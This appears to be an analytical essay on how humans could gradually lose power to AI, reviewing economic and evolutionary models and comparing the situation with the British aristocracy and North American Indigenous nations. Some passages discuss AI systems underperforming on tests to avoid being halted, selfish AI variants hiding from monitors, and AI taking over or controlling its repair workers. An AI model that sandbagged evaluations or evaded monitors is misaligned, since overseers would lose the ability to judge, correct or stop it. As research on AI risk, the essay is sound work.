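People who are no longer useful might still be able to do damage. Let γ be the fraction of its full potential output that the AI would lose in a conflict. The AI will then accept a human share of up to 1 − θ + γ, and humans who contribute nothing can stay above their old welfare if γ is larger than x_h. If they could destroy 20 units of output, γ would be 20% against an AI with κ at 100, which is enough when people need 10% of resources. Once κ reaches 1,000, γ falls to 2% and the threat is too weak, unless people by then need less than 2%.

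This kind of leverage protects the enclave Bales describes, where humans on Earth have weapons that make an attack not worth the retaliation. An enclave that takes few resources to maintain is easier to defend, because a smaller threat is enough to deter an attack. Mohseni does not call the arrangement mutualism, because the AI would be better off without the humans.

### Who has the leverage?

The grid crew in the earlier example can make demands because nobody else can operate the switches. If a second crew could do the same work, each would undercut the other until both received only what they would get without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens to identical suppliers no matter how much the AI needs what they supply. To make demands, people therefore need either a chokepoint, such as a machine only they can run, or an agreement to withhold their work together.

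In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something AI needs, such as the supply of computing power. This elite stays better off than before without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off even when θ is 0.5. Much of the gap comes from assuming that the 95% have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Still, humanity can look well off on average while most humans are worse off than before.

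An AI can also depend on people without needing their judgement. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cost-effectively. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers and hopes they would not put up with it. They would be essential as a group but might have no say. Their influence would depend on whether they could strike together and survive the consequences.

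Forecasts of how long AI will depend on people differ widely. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. He points to robots' poor hands, the cost of repairing them, and the unwritten knowledge of chip factory workers. Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and that companies will train AI on the factory workers' knowledge because it is profitable.

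AI can become self-sufficient in this sense while θ is still below 1, because AI systems that could manage without people might produce more with them. AI could also gain control before it becomes self-sufficient. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

### How much would the AI have to care?

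Once humans have no leverage, they can stay above their old welfare only if the AI cares about them. Leaving them x_h costs the AI κx_h of its goal and gives humans a welfare of 0.63. An AI that weighs the two according to α makes that sacrifice only if

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

With κ at 100 and s at 10, the sacrifice is 10 units and α must be at least 0.94. If κ rises to 10,000 while s stays at 10, α must be at least 0.9994. This is why Mohseni concludes that very capable AI needs to be almost perfectly aligned.

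If s grows as fast as κ, the sacrifice stays at 10 units and the minimum alignment stays at 0.94, however capable the AI becomes. If s grows faster, the minimum falls, reaching 0.14 when κ is 100 and s is 1,000. If the AI has all the bargaining power, these minimums rise to 0.96 and 0.21. The numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal, so the direction of change matters more than any particular value.

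Near-perfect alignment is therefore necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if the value the AI places on extra resources, relative to their value to humans, grows without limit as the AI becomes more capable. In the wider parameter test, 42% of cases required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did when that value stayed fixed.

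So far, people in the model have wanted only to consume. Mohseni separately considers people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Let c be the weight they put on control, ρ the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and g the value the AI gets from its goal, which now has an upper limit. A little more human control costs the AI goal value in proportion to ρg and raises human welfare in proportion to c. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans can be better off than before only if

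α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

With c at 0.3, ρ at 0.5 and g at 0.9, α must be at least 0.6. If better oversight raises ρ to 0.9, the minimum rises to 0.73, because the AI has more to lose by submitting to correction. Making resources more productive doesn't remove this requirement. People could live in great comfort on 0.1% of resources and still be worse off by their own standards, because they could no longer change what the AI did.

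This result assumes that no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing all control. The contented people Beren Millidge describes, who don't want to steer the universe, would presumably reject that assumption, so a comfortable niche might be enough for them. For people who accept the assumption, reversibility is part of what makes them well off, and an AI will let them keep it only if it cares about them to some degree.

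### When less caring variants spread

Even AIs that care enough to leave humans resources may not stay in the majority. Suppose some AI variants leave 10% of their resources to humans, others leave nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish variants spread unless they lose at least 10% of their resources to penalties on average. If monitors catch 30% of them and take half of their resources, the average penalty is 15% and the generous variants stay ahead. If the selfish variants learn to hide and monitors catch only 15%, the average penalty falls to 7.5% and the selfish variants take over.

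The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer honest monitors remain as selfish variants spread. With the original figures, the generous variants recover if selfish ones make up less than a third of the population, and die out otherwise.

A large human share is harder to protect from this kind of competition than a small one. If aligned variants leave humans only 0.1%, a selfish variant gains almost nothing by withholding it, and an expected penalty of just over 0.1% is enough to stop that variant from spreading. Selection might therefore erode any larger human share but leave a small niche intact.

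All of this depends on what makes a variant spread. At present, people choose which models to train, sell and retire. Mohseni counts those choices as penalties and cites Boudry and Friederich, who argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that such guided selection is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* likewise separates a "breeder" scenario from an "ecosystem" one, in which variants compete and spread with little oversight. Mohseni's result describes a serious threat in the ecosystem scenario, but a much weaker one as long as developers can tell which models are aligned and have reason to keep them.

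### Restarting AI systems after a failure

In Lo and Zhao's model, humans have leverage because they repair AI systems. Copies of the same model share weights, hardware and infrastructure, so one failure can stop them all. Humans then decide which copies to restore. In normal times, a copy can use all its resources to make more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or spend some of them on a service to humans, which they call aligned behaviour.

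Alignment works like insurance against failures after which a family of models needs humans to restore its copies. A family whose copies are all self-directed grows fastest until a failure, when humans may refuse to restore any of them. A mixed family, with some copies that help people, grows more slowly, but humans want those copies back. Over many failures, the mixed family can end up larger without any copy planning for it.

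Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. Let T be the chance that humans restore an aligned copy, while a self-directed copy has a chance of 1 − T. Finally, let R be the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity. If humans offer nothing but repairs, selection favours an aligned share of

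p/c − (1 − p)(1 − T + R)/(2T − 1),

or zero if the result is negative and 100% if it is above 1. With p at 5% and c at 10%, the aligned shares are as follows.

| Targeting accuracy T | R = 0 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 3% |
| 98% | 48% | 28% | 0% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |

If T is only 50%, selection favours no alignment at all, even if every AI system would die without human repairs. This dependence lets people influence AI behaviour only if they treat helpful and unhelpful systems differently.

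The AI systems could also stop needing human repairs. If they can protect themselves with fewer resources by investing in their own repair capacity than by serving humans, selection replaces all the service with investment at once. Or the AI population could grow until a fixed number of human engineers can do little for each copy, which raises R without any improvement in technology.

People could also stop targeting repairs at the systems that deserve them. Checking which systems deserve repair takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who skip the checks do better than those who make them. In the model, the habit of checking then dies out over human generations. Real institutions could pay inspectors out of taxes, but the model leaves this out.

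In Lo and Zhao's model, rewarding helpful systems in normal times works better than waiting for failures. They tested 400,000 combinations of parameters for AI that cannot restore itself, and selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. When humans also gave the systems they favoured a reward worth 20% of normal growth, the share was 36.4%. These percentages are not real-world probabilities, since nobody knows the real parameters.

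### Why dependent AI can't drive humans to zero

In the model, the human population grows at a fixed rate without AI. Aligned activity adds to that growth and self-directed activity subtracts from it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a unit of aligned activity adds twice as much as a unit of self-directed activity subtracts, and these effects can grow without limit, the human population eventually shrinks unless at least a third of AI activity is aligned. Selection may favour an aligned share of 20%, which helps people but is too low to prevent this decline.

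Whether people die out then depends on whether AI can restore itself. Suppose it can't, and the human capacity for repairs falls towards zero as the human population does. As people become fewer, each failure destroys more of the AI population. AI eventually becomes scarce enough relative to people that it does little harm, and the human population grows again. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions, and if the harm AI can do to human growth is limited, the human population can't decline towards zero for good.

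The proof does not show that humans recover fully or settle at a stable number. In one simulation, selection favours an aligned share of 20% when people need 32%, and the two populations boom and bust. People decline as AI spreads, AI collapses for lack of repairs, people recover, and AI spreads again. The proof sets no minimum population for the bad years. In reality, a few dozen survivors could die out by accident, whereas the simulated population never reaches exactly zero.

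The proof also doesn't cover who makes decisions. The human capacity for repairs depends on how many people there are, so workers who restart servers on instructions from an earpiece protect the species just as well as engineers who can refuse them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate these pressures and influence the institutions that control them. An AI that understood its dependence might look after its repair workers while making sure they could never refuse to work, in which case its need for them would secure their survival but give them no influence.

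If AI systems can restore themselves and outgrow humans without help, human extinction becomes possible, and luck can decide the outcome. A larger human population can do more repairs, which favours more alignment and so helps the population grow further. The same process works in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with identical starting conditions. In one, five AI failures in the first human generation slowed AI down long enough for the human population to get ahead, and it kept growing. In the other, there was only one failure, and the human population declined towards zero. Over 1,000 runs, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations 52% of the time.

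Reliable AI can also make the arrangement harder to reverse. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao assume that people who stay able to manage without AI have fewer children while AI works, but are the only people who have children when it fails. Selection then favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of failure in each generation divided by the proportion by which independence reduces offspring. If independence reduces offspring by 30% and the chance of failure is 15%, half the population stays independent. If the chance drops to 3%, only a tenth does, and fewer people can then restrain AI.

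The biological language makes some of these results look more precise than they are. Lo and Zhao assume direct effects of AI on human population growth without modelling wages, prices or governments. They also usually let AI behaviour adjust immediately to whatever selection favours. When they simulated the adjustment in three cases, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which they equate to 12 to 45 human generations. That would give people a long time to change the rules before the adjustment was complete.

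### Horses, wolves and mitochondria

Unequal partners in nature often get along, which seems to count against Mohseni's pessimism. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Mohseni replies that very unequal partnerships last when the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, or controls its reproduction.

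Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, descend from independent bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which now controls them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion altogether after it acquired another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Almost all other complex cells still have mitochondria, but these have no independence.

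Horses are closer to the human case because machines took over their work. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* gives a combined population of over 25 million in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960. According to *Show Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item, the number of horses on American farms had fallen every year since 1915, while the number of mules kept increasing until 1925.

Horses then found a niche, as people's affection for them has kept millions alive after most of their economic value disappeared. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put their number at about ten million. The USDA, the federal agriculture department, counted 3.6 million horses and ponies in 2012, but only included those on farms. It also found that most places that keep horses now have fewer than ten animals and keep them mainly for personal use or as part of a farm or ranch.

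Horses have no say in whether people keep them for riding. Kilby asked whether rising land prices and the loss of open space would turn riding into a rich person's hobby, and the answer depends on what human owners want and can afford. Humans start from a much stronger position than horses did, since they own property, make laws and can see the danger coming. But those advantages matter only while people can use them to withhold something or impose penalties.

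Domestication can also change the weaker partner. Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now* (2025) recounts that when wolves began living near humans around 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the more reactive ones, which made the genes behind that behaviour less common. If AI systems decided which human communities received land and energy, they might similarly favour those that caused the least trouble. Over generations, people could lose the inclination to object as well as the power.

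### Could AI just leave people alone?

The objection that humans will take few resources to support is partly right. Mohseni agrees that growth reduces how much an AI has to care, and the 0.14 example shows how large the effect can be. But an AI that doesn't care at all, and has nothing to fear from people, still loses something by supporting them. There may also be a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs. If s stops rising while κ continues to grow, the required alignment climbs towards 1 again.

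An AI might instead get everything it wants without affecting what humans have. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep the welfare they had before AI, even though bargaining has failed and the partnership has ended. This seems to be the best case for an enclave, and it depends on AI systems not competing with people for land and energy. If the systems expand elsewhere, the enclave's share of all resources still shrinks.

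Institutions might protect people even if AI systems want what people have. Mohseni considers two versions of this possibility. In the first, AI remains a tool, so ordinary people bargain with whoever controls it, and α measures how much those controllers care about everyone else. In the second, law binds AI systems that have their own goals, and someone has to enforce it. Once humans can't, enforcement must come from another AI that cares about humans, or from a constraint inside the AI itself, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.

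This leaves some room for institutions that people set up early. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt the move to more independent systems. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI tokens, the units of text that models process, and also recommends acting early, so that governments pass the tax before they come to rely on revenue from AI and lose their reason to look after citizens.

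The power to halt is the clearest form of reversibility in Mohseni's model, but people who expect to be powerless later may use it to stop a transition that could have benefited both sides. They do this because the AI can't credibly promise to treat them well once it is stronger. In a worked example with an uncaring AI, they stop the transition wastefully in 65% of the future situations considered. Increasing the AI's alignment to 0.8 raises this share to 86%, because people then have a better existing deal to protect. The waste disappears only when alignment passes about 0.995.

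People also have to know when to halt AI. If they stop every system they find to be highly capable, capable systems have a reason to do badly on tests. Mohseni shows that even aligned systems can have this reason if they value being allowed to continue. A test result would then reveal neither how capable a system was nor whether it cared about people. Mohseni therefore recommends also monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power AI uses still requires humans, because that dependence gives people the leverage to stop it.

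## The British landed aristocracy after industrialisation

Humans would enter an AI economy with bargaining power beyond their labour, because they own the land and the companies and run the governments. Britain's landed families once held a similar position. According to the London Review of Books' review of historian David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, they peaked in 1870, when they were the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe and probably in the world. Britain had been industrialising for about a century by then. Over the next hundred years, the landed families lost nearly all their political power.

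Millidge and Duvenaud both think human owners could decline as the British aristocracy did. Duvenaud says the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth and ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms". Millidge adds that some countries overthrew their aristocrats violently, but in many others the class declined peacefully. Historians' evidence supports both men on the aristocrats' loss of power, but the evidence on their wealth is more complicated.

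### Why landlords missed some of the new wealth

Millidge explains the change through rent. Before industrialisation everyone needed farmland, and a landlord knew roughly what each field would yield. Suppose a farm reliably produced £100 a year beyond what the tenant needed to live on. Many families wanted the farm, so the landlord could charge nearly all of the £100 in rent, and the tenant could never save enough to become a rival.

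A factory on the same land might make £1,000 a year or go bankrupt, and a landlord who knew only farming could not predict which. Other landlords nearby also had suitable fields, but few people knew how to run a factory. The factory owner might therefore pay £120 in rent, keep most of the profit and use it to build a second factory. Factory owners' fortunes could outgrow those of the landlords even though the landlords lost nothing.

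Many landlords did better than this account suggests. Rubinstein writes in *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* that from the 18th century many peers mined the coal under their estates and developed docks, railways and towns on them. The Grosvenor family owned almost worthless land in west London that became Mayfair, Pimlico and Chelsea. By 1874 the head of the family was Duke of Westminster and probably the richest man in Britain. He left an estimated £14 million in 1899, equivalent to about £1 billion a century later. By then his successor had about £4 billion.

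Families that owned only farmland were less lucky. Railways reached the North American prairies in the late 1870s, and cheap wheat arrived in Britain during a run of bad harvests. According to The New York Review of Books, only landowners with urban estates came through relatively unscathed. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late 19th century and the early 20th. Landowners' fortunes therefore depended on whether the new economy created demand for the land they happened to own. In an AI economy, people who own good data centre sites might prosper as the Grosvenors did, but most people own no such land.

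### Fortunes that recovered while their share shrank

Historians long relied on family letters, estate accounts and anecdotes to judge how poor the aristocrats became. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, instead collected the official valuations of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died. They adjusted each estate for prices to see whether peers became poorer in absolute terms, and separately for GDP per person to see whether they fell behind everyone else.

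During the farming slump, peers' wealth rose in real terms and roughly kept pace with GDP per person, even though the price of farmland collapsed. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money out of land. The large decline began only after the First World War. In an article for The Conversation, they put the average peer's wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the first decades of the 20th century and about £5 million later on. The median peer was still a millionaire in today's money in every decade.

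The averages then recovered, and Bond and Morton report in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) that by the end of the period peers were leaving as much in real terms as Victorian peers had, though less relative to the rest of the economy. If income per person has grown fivefold since a Victorian ancestor died, a peer who leaves the same real fortune has only a fifth as much relative to other people. The recent peers are therefore a clear case of relative but not absolute disempowerment. Duvenaud's description of aristocrats who ended up slightly poorer fits the mid-20th century better than the early 21st.

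These figures omit money in trusts and land tied up in family settlements. This is a serious gap, because most of the great families' land was held in such settlements. Bond and Morton argue that income from this land would still have reached the heirs' personal fortunes. That is reasonable, but an estate could lose much of its value without the figures showing it. The figures are better evidence that peers stayed rich than that their estates kept their value, since counting the missing wealth could only increase the peers' recorded fortunes.

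By 1930, the peerage also included families that had joined it since 1830. Rubinstein estimates that monarchs created 400 to 500 peerages between 1780 and 1880. Apart from the country's top judges, no more than about 20 of these new peers had made their money in middle-class ways, such as banking. No manufacturer received a peerage until the cotton manufacturer Edward Strutt did in 1856. Between 1880 and 1945, however, nearly half of new peerages went to businessmen, many of them much richer than the landed families. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* shows that their fortunes hid how much the peerage as a whole was declining between the wars.

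The aristocracy maintained its position partly by counting newcomers as aristocrats. Humanity could do something similar by granting AI systems citizenship and adding their wealth to the national total. The statistics would then look healthy, but the existing citizens would have no more wealth than they otherwise would have had.

Many landed families kept their estates. Nairn's *Landed England*, citing the historian F. M. L. Thompson, reports that perhaps a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the First World War. Much of this land went to tenant farmers. But Bond and Morton cite the historian John Beckett's estimate that in 1980 half of large landowners still had all or much of the core estate their family had owned a century earlier. Thompson opened a 1989 lecture, *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century*, by observing that people had announced the death of the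 landed order dozens of times, but it had never collapsed.

### Land without tenants' votes

Besides collecting rent, a landlord who owned a quarter of a county could once choose who farmed the land, expect deference from the neighbours and often influence who represented them in Parliament. A landlord who sold the estate and bought railway shares might have had a higher income, but would not have run the railway. Thompson suspected that aristocrats began to make this exchange in the 1880s, and Bond and Morton's results support this.

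Shareholders had less and less authority as companies grew. Rubinstein notes that early industrialists owned the companies they ran, while the chairmen of later, larger companies were increasingly managers who did not. Millidge expects this separation to go further with AI-run firms. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and have less time to spend on it. If the managers are AI systems that work faster than any person can follow, Millidge thinks humans could lose practical control well before they lose ownership. A book reviewer in The Spectator (1983) took it for granted that land no longer brought political power, while many, but by no means all, of the large estates had shrunk.

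The number of landowners in government fell more slowly than one might expect. The history blog richardjohnbr (2008) gives a count up to 1868, and richardjohnbr (2011) continues it to the First World War.

| Period | Cabinet ministers | Landowners among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–68 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 1868–86 | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| 1886–1914 | 101 | 49 | 49% |

The first row covers only major landowners, so the real fall may have been somewhat larger. Landed families' share of the Commons also fell. According to The New York Review of Books, noble and gentry families supplied 394 of the 652 MPs in 1880, or about 60%. Between the two world wars, barely one MP in ten had a landed background. The 2011 blog post gives landowners only 16% of seats in 1885, and industry and commerce 38%. It probably classes members by occupation, so that a squire's son who practised law counts as a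 lawyer. On that narrower count, landowners were far better represented in the cabinet than in the Commons, but on the broader count their shares of the two were similar around 1880.

### Votes, taxes and war

The share of men who could vote rose from about 12% before the Reform Act of 1832 to 17% after it, 33% after the reform of 1867 and around 55% after that of 1884. This is the obvious political explanation for the aristocracy's decline, but the landowners who passed the 1832 act did not mean to give up power. According to Lexden, the prime minister, Lord Grey, told the king that his bill would if anything benefit the landed interest, and called it "thoroughly aristocratic". The 1867 reform also seems to have done the aristocracy little harm. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) used the sudden change in the electorate to separate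 the reform's effect from other differences between constituencies, and found no effect on the aristocracy's political role.

That result concerns one reform, and votes mattered more once new parties competed for them. Bond and Morton attribute much of the aristocrats' political decline to the growth of these parties and to limits on the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, where hereditary peers sat by right. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government fought two elections over the issue and obtained the king's promise to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. In 1911 the Lords gave in and passed a law that stopped them from blocking tax laws and replaced their veto over most other laws with a power to delay them for about two years. Parliament cut that delay to one year in 1949.

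The aristocracy's great loss of wealth came later. The top rate of inheritance tax was 8% when the modern tax began in 1894. It reached 20% by the First World War and 40% in 1920, and eventually peaked at 80%. Peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 prices, than the earlier trend implied. These peers also lived through a depression and another war, so the tax may not explain the whole difference. But industrialists lost ground too. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of its wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s, and Bond and Morton find that peers' fortunes broadly followed those of other rich people.

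War was one reason the taxes rose. Bond and Morton cite research by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who argue that countries taxed the rich heavily after the First World War to compensate everyone else for their wartime sacrifices. Ordinary people had done most of the fighting and factory work, and governments might need them to do it again.

New forms of capital therefore made landlords a smaller part of the economy, and cheap foreign wheat made farmland lose its value, but neither made the average peer poor. Peers lost a large part of their wealth only after they had lost the power to block taxes on it. Parliament never abolished their property rights, which the courts continued to enforce, but it raised the tax rate. A government that answered mainly to AI systems could likewise tax away human owners' wealth without abolishing the property rights they rely on for protection.

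### Most other people gained

Kulveit and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, and one commenter replied that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good. The commenter argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret what happened to the aristocracy. On this account, industrialisation made most other people better off, and individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off because the economy was growing. The commenter thinks that AI systems with their own goals could likewise trade with humans to mutual benefit, and that these systems may have interests that deserve moral consideration.

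The first half of this reply fits the evidence fairly well. Peers lost much of their wealth for several decades, but those who lost it were still rich, and their descendants have had modern medicine. The second half is harder to apply to AI, because it is uncertain whether an AI system can enjoy anything, while the workers and shopkeepers who gained from industrialisation could clearly enjoy a better life.

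Suppose humans go from owning everything to owning 1% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold, so they have ten times as much as before. If the AI systems that own the rest have good lives, the world may contain vastly more happiness than it would have with humans in charge. If they feel nothing, 99% of the economy benefits nobody, apart from whatever it does for humans. If they can suffer and competition forces them to work in miserable conditions, more growth would make things worse. The commenter rejects a moral line between biological and silicon minds, and suggests one between minds that can feel and minds that can't. That seems a better line, but it makes the case for giving up human influence depend on knowing whether the AI systems can feel.

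This uncertainty supports Duvenaud's advice to keep control and decide later, since people might be unable to reverse a mistaken handover. But AI systems that can feel might suffer under human control while people waited to find out, just as each decade of government by landowners harmed most people in Britain.

The aristocrats could also join the people replacing them, an advantage that humans might lack. Only the eldest son normally inherited the title and the land. Younger sons had to earn a living, and Rubinstein notes that they married freely into the gentry and the upper middle class. Many aristocratic families therefore had relatives among the people who were gaining power. Humans cannot yet do the equivalent, but Millidge hopes that they might eventually upload their minds or merge with AI systems, and so explore the universe with them as equals.

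Other readers of the EA Forum post asked what humans could offer in trade once machines could do everything better. The commenter answered that humans would have property and that the law would protect it, as Hanson also hopes. Another reader asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. Aristocrats are a more hopeful comparison because they wrote many of the laws that later protected them. They also shared a language, a religion and a country with the people who eventually enforced those laws.

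### Can political power outlast economic weight?

Millidge expects humans' economic weight to shrink fairly quickly but thinks their political power on Earth will probably last longer, because states and their welfare systems have been growing stronger. On this view, voters could keep claiming part of the AI economy's income after they had stopped contributing to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that a state funded by AI profits, like one funded by oil, would have little reason to respond to its citizens.

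Aristocrats kept political office after land lost its dominance. Landowners still held about half of cabinet posts between 1886 and 1914, when farmland was losing most of its value and, by the narrower count, businessmen outnumbered landowners in the Commons. They kept their seats in the Lords far longer. In 1999, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*, Tony Blair's government removed most of about 750 hereditary peers but let 92 stay temporarily to avoid a rebellion. The last of these seats ended on 29 April 2026. The House of Lords Library counts 29 hereditary members who received life peerages, which let them stay but not pass on their seats. According to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026), 26 of these life peerages followed a deal that let the law ending hereditary seats pass through the Lords.

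Hereditary peers could therefore still bargain more than a century after 1911, by making it inconvenient to remove them. But they won little, and by then their chamber could delay most laws by a year and stop almost none. Duvenaud's other example, the monarchy, is more extreme. Kings once had absolute power, and the 2026 law removing the hereditary peers still needed King Charles's assent, but that assent was a formality. He could not realistically have refused, so under the definition used here he had no share in the decision.

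The Lords also lost most of their power less than two years after using their veto to block the 1909 budget, which the government badly wanted. Before then, a Liberal government could put up with the veto. Political authority may survive for a long time without economic weight if its holders rarely obstruct anyone stronger, but in that case it has little effect on events.

Rising businessmen had their own reason to be patient, since they wanted titles and country houses. Nairn describes a middle class that accepted the landowners' political and cultural leadership as a condition of its own existence. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up some respect for human institutions, but it is much less likely that an AI-run firm would accept slower growth in exchange for a title.

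It also matters why power passed to ordinary people and not just to factory owners. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political rights had stronger armies and economies. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocratic states that needed educated citizens and became democracies about two generations later. Another possible explanation is fear of revolt. Aidt and Franck, in *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, studied how members of Parliament voted on the 1832 reform and found that the threat of revolution affected supporters and opponents of the bill differently. They found only mixed support for the theory that economic modernisation caused the reform.

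If need was the main cause, AI could reverse it. The economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that 19th-century motors and electric circuits replaced muscles and made human brains more useful. They allowed many more people to work in the offices and networks that run large organisations, and this larger educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace these workers, and Myerson warns that fewer people might then direct bigger organisations. He suggests taxing AI to pay for human education, which might slow the decline in people's skills but would not by itself make employers need those skills.

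Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why the peers kept legal privileges for generations after the state had stopped needing them as a class. But there were only a few hundred peers, they already had money, and their seats burdened other people very little. Billions of people living on a share of AI profits would claim much more in absolute terms, although it might be just as small a share of a vastly larger economy. Millidge's expectation seems more plausible for rights that cost AI-run firms little, such as a pension that falls as a share of GDP each year, than for the right to stop those firms from building.

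Competition between countries could narrow the choice further, even if every citizen keeps the vote. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge and then find the competitive disadvantage too great, whichever party wins. He notes that no government held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Voters might in principle be free to choose a slower, more human-run economy, but they would have to accept falling behind a rival country that chose differently.

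## Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada

Indigenous nations in North America, unlike the British aristocracy, have mostly had to defend themselves under laws that other people wrote. Kulveit and colleagues use these nations' cultures to illustrate relative disempowerment, in which people keep or gain wealth but lose influence. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media spread cultural knowledge further. Tribes also have closer ties with one another, but their cultures are marginal within the countries around them.

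The 2020 US census counted 9.7 million people, 2.9% of the population, who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. The federal government holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, roughly 2.5% of the country's land. Tribal casinos and other gaming businesses took in nearly $44 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 0.15% of GDP. Tribes have other businesses too, so their full share of the economy is larger. In Canada, the 2021 census counted 1.8 million Indigenous people, 5% of the population.

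These nations are also governments, which an example about culture leaves out. The United States recognises 575 tribes, and several other groups are asking Congress for recognition. Their history is evidence of how much a community can decide for itself inside a larger order, and of how easily outsiders can take that authority away.

The history of Indigenous nations is much weaker evidence of how people might lose power to AI in the first place. Government action, rather than competition from cheaper rivals, made these nations small. The Menominee of Wisconsin occupied an estimated 10 million acres in the 1800s, according to Wisconsin First Nations' *Brief History*, and seven treaties with the United States reduced this to about 235,000. From 1887 the federal government divided many tribes' shared land into individual plots and opened the remainder to settlers. Officials also removed large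 numbers of children from their families, which Justice Gorsuch (2023), in *Haaland v. Brackeen*, identifies as the direct cause of a later law on Indian child custody. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, requires no conquest, and humans today hold all the legal authority that AI systems might one day acquire.

### What tribal governments control

A federally recognised tribe deals with the United States as one government with another. It decides who its members are and can make laws and run courts on its own land. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) notes that tribal sovereignty is older than the US Constitution. States have little authority over tribes unless Congress grants it.

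Tribes also have some authority beyond their reservations. Under the Indian Child Welfare Act, the custody law that Gorsuch discusses, a tribe can intervene when a state court is placing a child from that tribe in foster care. Indian families from any tribe normally take priority over unrelated non-Indian families, and the child's tribe can change the order of priority. In one of the disputes behind the Supreme Court case *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), a Texas tribe wanted to move a baby from her adoptive parents' home in Nevada to its reservation, although her non-Indian birth mother objected. The tribe withdrew after the mother and the adoptive parents joined a lawsuit against the act.

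Congress granted this authority and could take it back. It is the tribes' main protection against the states, but also the greatest threat to their self-government. In *Haaland v. Brackeen*, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may "limit, modify or eliminate" tribes' powers of self-government. The Court added that Congress's power over Indian affairs is not absolute, but acknowledged that it had only rarely found a law that went too far. Several tribes had nevertheless joined the case to defend that power, because the child welfare law depends on it.

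The justices upheld the law by seven votes to two, but did not decide whether its preferences discriminate by race, because none of the people suing had legal standing to raise the question. *Federal Indian Law as Method* reports that several justices had doubted during oral argument whether laws favouring Indian people could survive such a challenge. *Revising the Indian Plenary Power Doctrine* describes Gorsuch's call to rethink how much power Congress has over tribes. A tribe could therefore gain or lose a great deal from a case between other people, whatever its members wanted.

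Outsiders even decide which nations count as governments. Since 1980 the Department of the Interior has approved 18 petitions for recognition and denied 34. A group has to prove, among other things, that it has been a distinct community with political authority over its members since 1900. Some groups in Virginia struggled to prove this because a 1924 state law had removed every racial category except "white" and "colored" from official records. The Lumbee of North Carolina received partial recognition in 1956 and full recognition only in December 2025, when Congress included it in the annual defence bill.

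### How Congress terminated the Menominee

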